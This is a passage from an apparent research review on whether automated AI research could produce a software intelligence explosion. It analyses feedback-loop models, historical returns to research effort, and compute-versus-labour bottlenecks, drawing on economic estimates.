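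An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many steps in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that one occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and $A$ grows without bound. Extra progress per step can't compensate for slow steps. If the $n$th step takes $1/n$ years, the total time is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if each step multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. If the $n$th step instead takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, the total is finite, and there is an asymptote even if the step adds only $1/n$ to $A$.

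The generation time can be as short as seconds for rewriting the scaffold, the program that surrounds a model and manages its work. It is months for better pretraining, the long first phase of training, and decades for a new way of making chips. The quick loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system a good researcher, so they probably run out of improvements soon. Pretraining is the more serious constraint. According to Chan and colleagues, leading training runs can take three months or more.

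Eth and Davidson reply that training runs can get shorter. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the last, all of them together take 20 months. At 75 per cent, they take eight. But shortening runs uses some of the gains that would otherwise make the models better. A developer could use a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency to make runs a third as long with ten times as much effective training, and the loop would then accelerate less than the simple model predicts. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that keeping the returns above 1 might leave no gains for shortening runs. They expect long training runs to delay an explosion but probably not to prevent it.

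If generation time hits a floor, Ord expects four phases. In the first, AI progress is exponential at the pace human researchers set. In the second, AI takes over the work, the generation time falls, and the growth rate itself rises. In the third, the generation time stops falling and growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. In the fourth, the software approaches a ceiling and progress levels off. Only the second phase would look like an explosion on a graph of growth rates, but the third could bring most of the change.

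This makes an explosion hard to recognise from data. Growth rates that rise by ten percentage points each month, from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and so on, never produce an asymptote, though they look like the approach to one. Whether an asymptote exists depends on how the loop behaves at levels of $A$ that nobody has reached. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. He adds that the absence of an asymptote is little comfort, since AI research running at a steady ten times its human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year.

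Ord's remaining correction is that $A$ measures efficiency, not intelligence. This makes the model conservative in one way, since AI researchers could work on both and would presumably choose the better mixture. But the model could also overstate the feedback loop. Much recent AI progress relies on training with tasks whose answers a program can check, and even unlimited efficiency might not produce good work where no such check exists.

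A measure can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. When a machine becomes perfectly reliable, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100 per cent. Ord sees a similar problem in METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

### Two conditions instead of one

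Everything so far assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli (October 2026) considers the period before that, when people still do the tasks that AI can't. What happens then depends on how far AI's work and people's work can replace each other.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the $\sigma$ in Tadepalli's ceiling on research output. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When it is infinite, either input can fully replace the other. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When one input becomes nearly free, using more of it can raise output without limit if the two are substitutes, but only up to a ceiling set by the other input if they are complements.

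The research tasks in the model are complements. The working value of 0.61 for $\sigma$ comes from an economic model by Epoch AI, and nobody has measured it for AI research itself. Better technology helps in two ways. It raises efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can do, in proportion to $A^{\eta}$. It also raises capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, so that the share left to people shrinks in proportion to $A^{-\mu}$. The loop accelerates only if two kinds of returns are both above 1:

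$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

The efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the familiar ratio $\lambda/\beta$, adjusted for how $A$ is measured. The capability returns, $r_C$, are a new quantity, the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Neither condition can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks reserved for people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers spreads over more and more tasks. This frees the people who used to do those tasks, but total output can never exceed what the existing people and AI workers could supply together. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines how the loop behaves.

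Tadepalli estimates $r_E$ by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency on a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an $r_E$ of 1.07.

No one can directly observe the share of research that AI can do, so the estimate of $r_C$ uses METR's time horizon instead. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. In METR's collection of tasks, each time the task length doubles, about 40 per cent of the remaining hours of work are in tasks longer than that. If AI research follows the same pattern, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. Under that assumption, the estimated capability returns are 3.45.

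Both figures are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Best estimate | Median of simulations | 95 per cent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

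A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the more limiting factor in 80 per cent of simulations. Knowing more about how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs exactly.

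The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling cost of running open models, which alone would put the returns at 1.36. A sixth goes to an estimate that excludes gains appearing only in larger training runs, which alone would put the returns at about 0.1. The low estimate may be more relevant when computing power is fixed, as it is in a software intelligence explosion, and the average hides how much the result depends on which estimate is used.

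The capability figure is less secure than it looks, because only 15 of the tasks behind it took people more than four hours. Counting tasks above one hour instead lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, as does assuming that tasks can't replace one another at all ($\sigma = 0$). Either change alone leaves the condition satisfied, but together they lower the returns to about 0.5. The model also leaves out research compute, so a compute shortage could stop an explosion that the model allows.

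Explosive growth is more likely in models that include hardware and the wider economy in the feedback loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two kinds of feedback: research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's on capability.

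### Where direction enters the equations

Jones's equation has no separate term for how well researchers choose what to work on. The quality of those choices is part of $\delta$, the productivity of research labour, which the models hold constant. This amounts to assuming that a million AI researchers will direct their effort as well as a few thousand human researchers did.

If AI researchers chose worse by some fixed factor, the loop would be slower but no less explosive. Halving $\delta$ doubles every doubling time, so the 64 months in the example become 128. But the acceleration can disappear if the choices get worse as the loop proceeds, for instance because the same few people have to direct ever more AI researchers. If $\delta$ falls in proportion to $A^{-\gamma}$, the condition for acceleration changes from $\lambda > \beta$ to $\lambda > \beta + \gamma$. In the example, $\lambda$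 exceeds $\beta$ by 0.3, so the acceleration disappears if productivity per researcher falls by 19 per cent with each doubling of the software. In this model, the objection from direction can therefore succeed without a dramatic failure of judgement.

Eth and Davidson, however, expect abundant AI labour to improve research choices, because AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment runs, compare many more candidate projects, and stop a run as soon as it has answered its question. If this raised productivity by 23 per cent with each doubling, the same arithmetic would turn the fading loop in the last column of the table into steady exponential growth. There are no data on fully automated research to show which way productivity would move.

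The target is part of the definition of $A$. Eth and Davidson say that an improvement in ability "doubles" the software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would, so every increase in $A$ helps research by definition. That is reasonable for a model, but a company can't measure $A$ directly, and Chan and colleagues call it frustratingly unclear how to weigh gains in ability against gains in efficiency. Because the equations assume that the loop has a usable target, they can't show that it does.

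Tadepalli's model allows for judgement as one of the tasks that AI may or may not be able to do, but its calibration distinguishes tasks only by length. Once the time horizon passes one hour, the model treats every one-hour task as automated, including an hour spent deciding which project to pursue. The tasks in METR's collection also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, so the rapid growth of the horizon reflects how AI performs when somebody else has set the goal.

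Suppose instead that choosing directions makes up 5 per cent of research and that people always do it. If no other work can substitute for it, unlimited AI labour raises research output at most twentyfold. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for $\sigma$, the limit is about 2,000-fold. The model also can't show an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, because an AI that chose directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that one task.

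## Whether progress scales with research effort

Models of the feedback loop need values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from research done by people. Over the past century, companies and governments added researchers to many fields, so economists can compare the growth in research effort with the progress that followed.

### More researchers, steady progress

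Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known comparison. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{(dA/dt)/A}{L}$$

Research effort, $L$, is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so paying the same people more doesn't count as extra effort. If 1,000 researchers improve a product by 10 per cent a year, and a decade later the same 10 per cent takes 2,000 researchers, research productivity has halved.

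| Field | Research effort | Progress | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | doubled about every two years throughout | down 18-fold |
| US corn yields, 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | yields almost doubled, but growth slowed | down about 50-fold |
| New medicines approved in the US, 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | yearly approvals almost doubled | down 5-fold |
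| Whole US economy, since the 1930s | up 23-fold | productivity growth fell by nearly half | down 41-fold |

The corn figures cover only seed research. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection slows the growth in measured effort, but research productivity still falls.

The chip figures support optimistic and pessimistic readings equally well. An eighteenfold increase in researchers kept Moore's law going for four decades, so extra effort did produce steady progress. But each doubling took more research than the one before. In Jones's equation with no duplication penalty, a staff that stayed at its 1971 size would have raised chip density about a thousandfold by 2014, compared with the actual increase of about three-million-fold.

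Whether a feedback loop would accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how many times output doubles for each doubling of effort. Falling research productivity does not settle the question, because returns can still be high. Research productivity for chips fell sharply, but chip density doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times, so the returns were about 5. For corn, effort doubled four and a half times while yields doubled slightly less than once, which puts the returns at about 0.2. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate a $\beta$ of 3.1, which implies returns of about 0.3 if there is no duplication penalty.

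Eth and Davidson cite similarly high figures for computing power per dollar, about 7 for hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both may be too high, because manufacturing experience and larger production runs also made chips cheaper.

### Disputes over the measure

*Should-Read*, a note from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. The number of transistors added to a chip each year grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so output per researcher rose 165,000-fold. Measured by percentage growth, the same data show an 18-fold fall in research productivity.

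For crops, the change of units makes little difference. Corn yields almost doubled, so research productivity fell 50-fold when progress is measured in percentages and still fell more than 20-fold when it is measured in bushels. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from Epoch AI, recommends choosing the scale on which exponentially growing effort eventually brings exponential growth in the technology. Chip density meets this criterion when measured in percentages.

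Critics also doubt that dividing spending by wages measures effort accurately. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Ekerdt and Wu that the next researcher a field hires may be less productive than the average one already there. If so, a field that expands 18-fold may get much less than 18 times the effective effort, and some of the apparent depletion of ideas is a decline in researchers' average ability. This could explain part of the result for chips. To explain all of it, the average chip researcher in 2014 would have to be only one eighteenth as productive as in 1971.

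The figure for the whole economy has a further weakness, because economists can't observe productivity directly. They infer it from the economic growth that remains after they account for labour, education and capital. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates for China after 1978. One, based on official output figures, puts productivity growth at 3.6 per cent a year. The other, based on a data series with higher output in 1978, puts it close to zero. Dividing each by the same growth in research would therefore give substantial returns in the first case and almost none in the second. American data are less controversial, but economists infer productivity from them in the same way.

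Older studies tried to estimate $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, mostly from patents and national statistics. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of $\lambda$ that range from 0.10 to 0.85. With a thousand times the research labour, progress would be twice as fast at the low end of that range and about 355 times as fast at the high end. The estimates of $\beta$ range from almost 1 to below zero, which would mean that existing ideas make new ones easier to find. When $\beta$ is close to zero, a small error in its estimate greatly changes the returns.

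### Estimates for software

A software intelligence explosion depends on the returns to research effort in AI software, which are harder to measure than those in chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as central to several disputes, including one over how the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute.

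Erdil and colleagues think that dividing one growth rate by the other, as Tadepalli does, gives only rough estimates. They instead fit Jones's equation to the data, allowing for random jumps and fluctuations. Their most detailed case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. From 2013 to 2024, its developers kept reducing the computing power it needs to play at a given strength. They estimate returns of 0.83 for Stockfish, slightly too low for an accelerating loop.

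Eth and Davidson use this estimate along with Epoch AI's figures for four other fields: 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing programs need, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They add a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, since the median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems while American jobs and degrees in computing grew by about 7 per cent a year. Most programmers don't design algorithms, however, and Eth and Davidson put little trust in this figure.

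Measures of training efficiency also leave out much of what developers do to improve a finished model, and they capture new abilities poorly. Eth and Davidson think correcting for either omission might raise the estimated returns by as much as a factor of two. Their best guess is that returns are between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. The upper part of that range is based more on these adjustments than on the measurements for AI.

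In more recent estimates, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, and Tadepalli uses the number of staff at AI companies.

| Field | Returns | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
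| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The ranges account only for statistical uncertainty, not for the possibility that the researchers measured the wrong thing.

### Why the estimates are fragile

Jones's equation has three unknown constants, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of the technology, and more to allow for noise. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for language models, so they assumed a constant rate of progress. They suspect, however, that progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before answering.

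Erdil and colleagues also checked whether measures of research effort help to explain progress. Often, none of the measures fit the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This doesn't show that the research achieved nothing, because when effort and progress both rise fairly smoothly for a decade, many explanations fit about equally well. Dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort hides this problem. If a program improved by 20 per cent a year purely because of faster computers, while its staff grew by 10 per cent a year, the division would still give returns of about 2.

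In AI, computing power has grown along with the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that the software efficiency of language models tripled each year after late 2022, while OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute 3.7-fold. Attributing the efficiency gains to staff alone gives returns of about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill instead give compute about two thirds of the weight, which is their guess at its share of research budgets, and this lowers the returns to just under 1. They calculate that a project whose research compute stopped growing might get only a third of its estimated returns, which would put even language models below 1.

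Another problem is deciding which research to count. Language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network, and much of the inspiration for these connections came from computer vision. A count of language papers misses that work. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count would probably raise the estimated returns to research effort, because research outside the AI companies has grown more slowly than research inside them, so the same progress would correspond to fewer doublings of effort.

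The measure of progress matters just as much. Eth and Davidson report two estimates of how quickly image-recognition systems became more efficient to train. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The returns of 1.4 for image recognition are based on the nine-month figure. If efficiency had doubled every 16 months while research effort grew at the same rate, the returns would be about 0.8. In Tadepalli's simulations, a software intelligence explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

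### Effort and direction in the same data

If the objection from direction is right, effort yields little when nothing steers it. Bloom and colleagues' data can't test this directly, because every field they studied had something definite to improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of an acre. They included only cases in which they could match a measurable output to the research behind it. They left out the falling price of light because too many kinds of research had contributed to it, from generators to compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. A field in which nobody can agree on what counts as progress could not be included either. The data therefore support the claim that effort brings progress towards a known target, but they don't show what happens without one.

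A clear target isn't enough for high returns, either. Chess developers can test a change by having the new version play the old one, which is about as good a test as any field has. Yet the central estimate for chess is below 1, while the estimate for language models, where improvement is much harder to define, is almost 2. The ranges overlap slightly, so the difference may not be real. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. A model based only on the number of researchers can't account for that timing.

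Studies of research funding come closer to separating direction from effort. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared American biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied mostly on grants from the National Institutes of Health. The Hughes institute funds people instead of projects, commits to them for years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health grants are shorter and tied to a detailed plan. The study weighted the prize winners so that their earlier record as a group matched that of the Hughes scientists.

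The Hughes scientists, who had more freedom, published 39 per cent more papers, and 96 per cent more papers in the most cited 1 per cent. They also had more failures, with 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before. But they usually had more money too, so the study doesn't hold effort constant. The institute also selected them for their promise, which the weighting can only partly correct for.

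Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied a cleaner case, the United States Air Force's research awards for small firms. Conventional competitions specified the technology the Air Force wanted, while open competitions let firms propose their own ideas. The study compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital by roughly five percentage points, and also led to more patents and more military contracts outside the award programme. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these. However, the two kinds of competition attracted different firms, and a conventional award may produce something useful to the Air Force that venture capitalists don't value.

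These results count against central planning of research, but they don't show that research can do without direction. The Hughes scientists and the firms in the open competitions had their own directions, chosen by people who knew the work. Both studies mainly compare the good judgement of people close to the research with aims fixed in advance, and in both, the effort achieved more when those people chose the direction.

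The effect in the Hughes study can be roughly compared with the value of extra labour. If top papers measure progress, and the whole 96 per cent gain comes from freedom to choose, a laboratory would need 2.3 times as many researchers to gain as much with $\lambda$ at 0.8. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, near the low end of the older estimates, it would need 29 times as many. Better direction therefore replaces more labour in fields where extra researchers add less. Even a 29-fold increase is small next to the increases in labour that the argument from speed predicts. But all the scientists in the study were accomplished, so it shows the value of giving good researchers more freedom, and provides little evidence of how much would be lost if the researchers had no judgement at all.

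### From human researchers to AI workers

Some limits on human research would not apply to AI workers. A company that goes from a thousand copies of a model to a million doesn't have to hire less able ones, so any part of the historical decline that came from falling average ability would not recur. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than people do, because they can share databases in a way that people can't share memories. But identical copies tend to have the same ideas, which could lead them to duplicate more work, and no one has measured which effect is larger.

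The historical estimates also come from periods when research effort grew much more slowly, a concern that Ho and Whitfill share with Chan and colleagues. The difference between a $\lambda$ of 0.7 and one of 0.8 hardly matters when effort grows by 4 per cent. But if effort grows a millionfold, progress becomes about 16,000 times as fast with a $\lambda$ of 0.7 and about 63,000 times as fast with 0.8.

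Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative to Jones's equation, from the economist Philip Trammell, in which the usefulness of extra effort depends on how good the software already is. Adding many researchers then can't produce unlimited progress immediately, because they first need better software to build on. However, this version is even harder to estimate than Jones's.

An estimate based on the number of researchers also doesn't measure the effect of making researchers smarter. Human researchers' abilities have stayed within a narrow range, so the historical data include nothing like a model twice as capable as the last. The returns measured for people are therefore most informative about AI systems that work much like today's researchers and expand gradually, and less so as the systems become more numerous or more capable than any workforce in the data.

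Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of the historical record. They propose measuring how much software progress comes from better training data, since a large contribution would make an explosion less likely. They also propose giving groups of researchers randomly sized compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. This would separate the researchers' contribution from that of their computers, which isn't possible with the existing data.

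## Whether progress scales with computing power

AI companies have added chips along with researchers, so their past progress reflects growth in both. In a software intelligence explosion, however, research labour would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same.

Progress depends on computing power because most ideas in AI research need a training run before anyone knows whether they work. Suppose a laboratory's staff think of 100 ideas a month, and it has enough compute to test 100. If AI researchers raise the number of ideas to 100,000, the laboratory can still test only 100 a month. It can choose better ideas and plan the experiments more carefully, but the other 99,900 have to wait. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that compute also depends on researchers, since without them there is nothing worth running. AI researchers also need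 chips to run on, so a company that adds more AI researchers without improving its software has fewer chips left for experiments.

### Labour and compute in one equation

Economists often describe a pair of inputs like this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

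Here $K$ is research compute, $L$ is research labour, and $\gamma$ is the weight of compute. $F$ is the effective research effort that compute and labour produce together, and it replaces $L$ in Jones's equation. The elasticity $\sigma$ now describes how well labour can substitute for compute, instead of how well one research task can substitute for another.

Give the two inputs equal weight and set both to 1 at the start, so that $F$ is also 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula becomes

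$$F = \frac{1}{0.5/K + 0.5/L}$$

With $K$ fixed at 1, the first term in the denominator stays at 0.5 however large $L$ becomes, so $F$ can never exceed 2. If $\sigma$ is 2, the formula becomes $F = (0.5\sqrt{K} + 0.5\sqrt{L})^2$, and the labour term grows without limit as $L$ increases.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Complements ($\sigma = 0.5$) | Borderline ($\sigma = 1$) | Substitutes ($\sigma = 2$) |
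|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

The question is hard to settle from experience because when labour doubles (first row), the three cases differ by only about a tenth, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy data. But they differ enormously at the scale predicted in the argument from speed.

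Output can have a high ceiling even when inputs are complements. Unlimited labour raises output by a factor of $(1/\gamma)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. With equal weights, this factor is 2 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 512 when $\sigma$ is 0.9. However, output approaches the higher ceiling slowly, and a millionfold increase in labour raises it only about 88-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive when the feedback loop accelerates in each case. If labour and compute are substitutes, it accelerates when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, as in the models without research compute. In the borderline case, it accelerates only when $(1-\gamma)\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, $\beta$ at 0.5 and equal weights, the loop meets the first condition but not the second, because $(1-\gamma)\lambda$ is only 0.4. If the inputs are complements, the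 loop accelerates only when $\beta$ is below zero, which means that ideas get easier to find. A fixed human staff would then also produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

A loop that hits the ceiling can still speed up research for a while. With a ceiling of 2 and the same $\lambda$ and $\beta$, unlimited labour makes progress 1.74 times as fast at first. By the time the software is three times as efficient, the growth rate has fallen back to its level before the speed-up.

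Tadepalli's post uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's version of the borderline case, in which software progress is proportional to $L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$. With $K$ fixed, a thousand times the labour $L$ yields roughly 45 times the progress.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Nobody has yet given an AI laboratory a thousand times the labour and no more chips. Whitfill and Wu instead estimate $\sigma$ from prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute buys much more compute per employee, while a company that can't hardly changes the mix. If companies minimise their costs,

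$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ their wage and $r$ the price of compute. The slope of this line is the elasticity.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations. Staff numbers come from the company database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, Whitfill and Wu use the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. They had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on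 a news report that OpenAI's research spending was a third of its training spending in 2024.

This gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

However, a unit of compute may be the wrong thing to count. If the results of an experiment are reliable only at close to the size of the best current models, then experiments get more expensive as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

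$$E = x\,\frac{K}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

$K_{\text{train}}$ is the compute used to train frontier models, and $x$ measures how much researchers can scale down a run and still learn as much from it. If a run a thousandth of the size is enough, $x$ is 1,000. In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

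The answer changes because, relative to wages, compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose that wages double, the cost of a calculation halves, and the largest training run uses ten times as many calculations. Relative to a salary, a calculation now costs a quarter as much as before, and a full-size experiment costs two and a half times as much. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If calculations are the input, companies spent more on something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that it was replacing labour. If experiments are the input, they spent more on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

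| Data | $\sigma$, counting compute | $\sigma$, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the first estimate in the last row is below 1, the dividing line in the theory. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325 times the original effort.

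The second estimate has a more serious weakness, because it sets research compute at a third of training compute, which means the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. But if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the first estimate, and doing so changed it completely. Like the historical estimates of returns, both estimates also come from far smaller increases in labour than a take-off would bring.

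### Gains that appear only at large scale

Research compute would matter less if small experiments reliably showed which algorithms are better. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the largest past gains depended on scale. They were trying to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

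They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and removed its newer components one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the components had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including replacing an older type of network called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

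They then trained both types of network in a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, they extrapolate a 352-fold gap. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings of efficiency, of which 10.4 depend on scale.

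For someone training models with only $10^{16}$ operations, progress over the whole period was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in a decade. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use, since an algorithm might look worse than its rivals until somebody trains it at scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a similar dependence into its forecasts by assuming that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

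The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters (their adjustable numbers), and it is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success.

Scale-dependence also weakens the case for an explosion less than the historical total suggests. A laboratory that invented the Transformer on 2023's computers would have gained the full factor of 352 at once. Holding compute fixed removes only the part of the gain that comes from chips added after the discovery. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026.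 Its old algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ to match the new model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the new algorithms and only $10^{25}$ operations. The old algorithms would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match it, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so Davidson judges the bias to be small. On the logarithmic scale used to estimate returns, 2.5 is about a quarter less than 3.3. A correction of that size would lower returns of 1.3 to about 1. Several central estimates for AI software are close to 1, so even a modest bias could determine whether the loop accelerates. Davidson urges companies to train their new algorithms at last year's scale and publish the results, which could settle the question.

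### Large gains from moderate training runs

Information Anthropic released in December 2026 seems to favour algorithms over compute as the main source of progress. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and that outsiders have typically overestimated this number. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that progress may speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

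This is good evidence against the view that better models come mainly from ever larger training runs, but weaker evidence against scale-dependence. A run of $10^{26}$ operations is more than 7,000 times the size of the 2023 runs in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, so it would already be large enough for an algorithm that needs scale. It is also hard to infer the trend from an upper limit, because a model just under it could still have used several times as much compute as its predecessor. And the statement covers only most models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, notes that it is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

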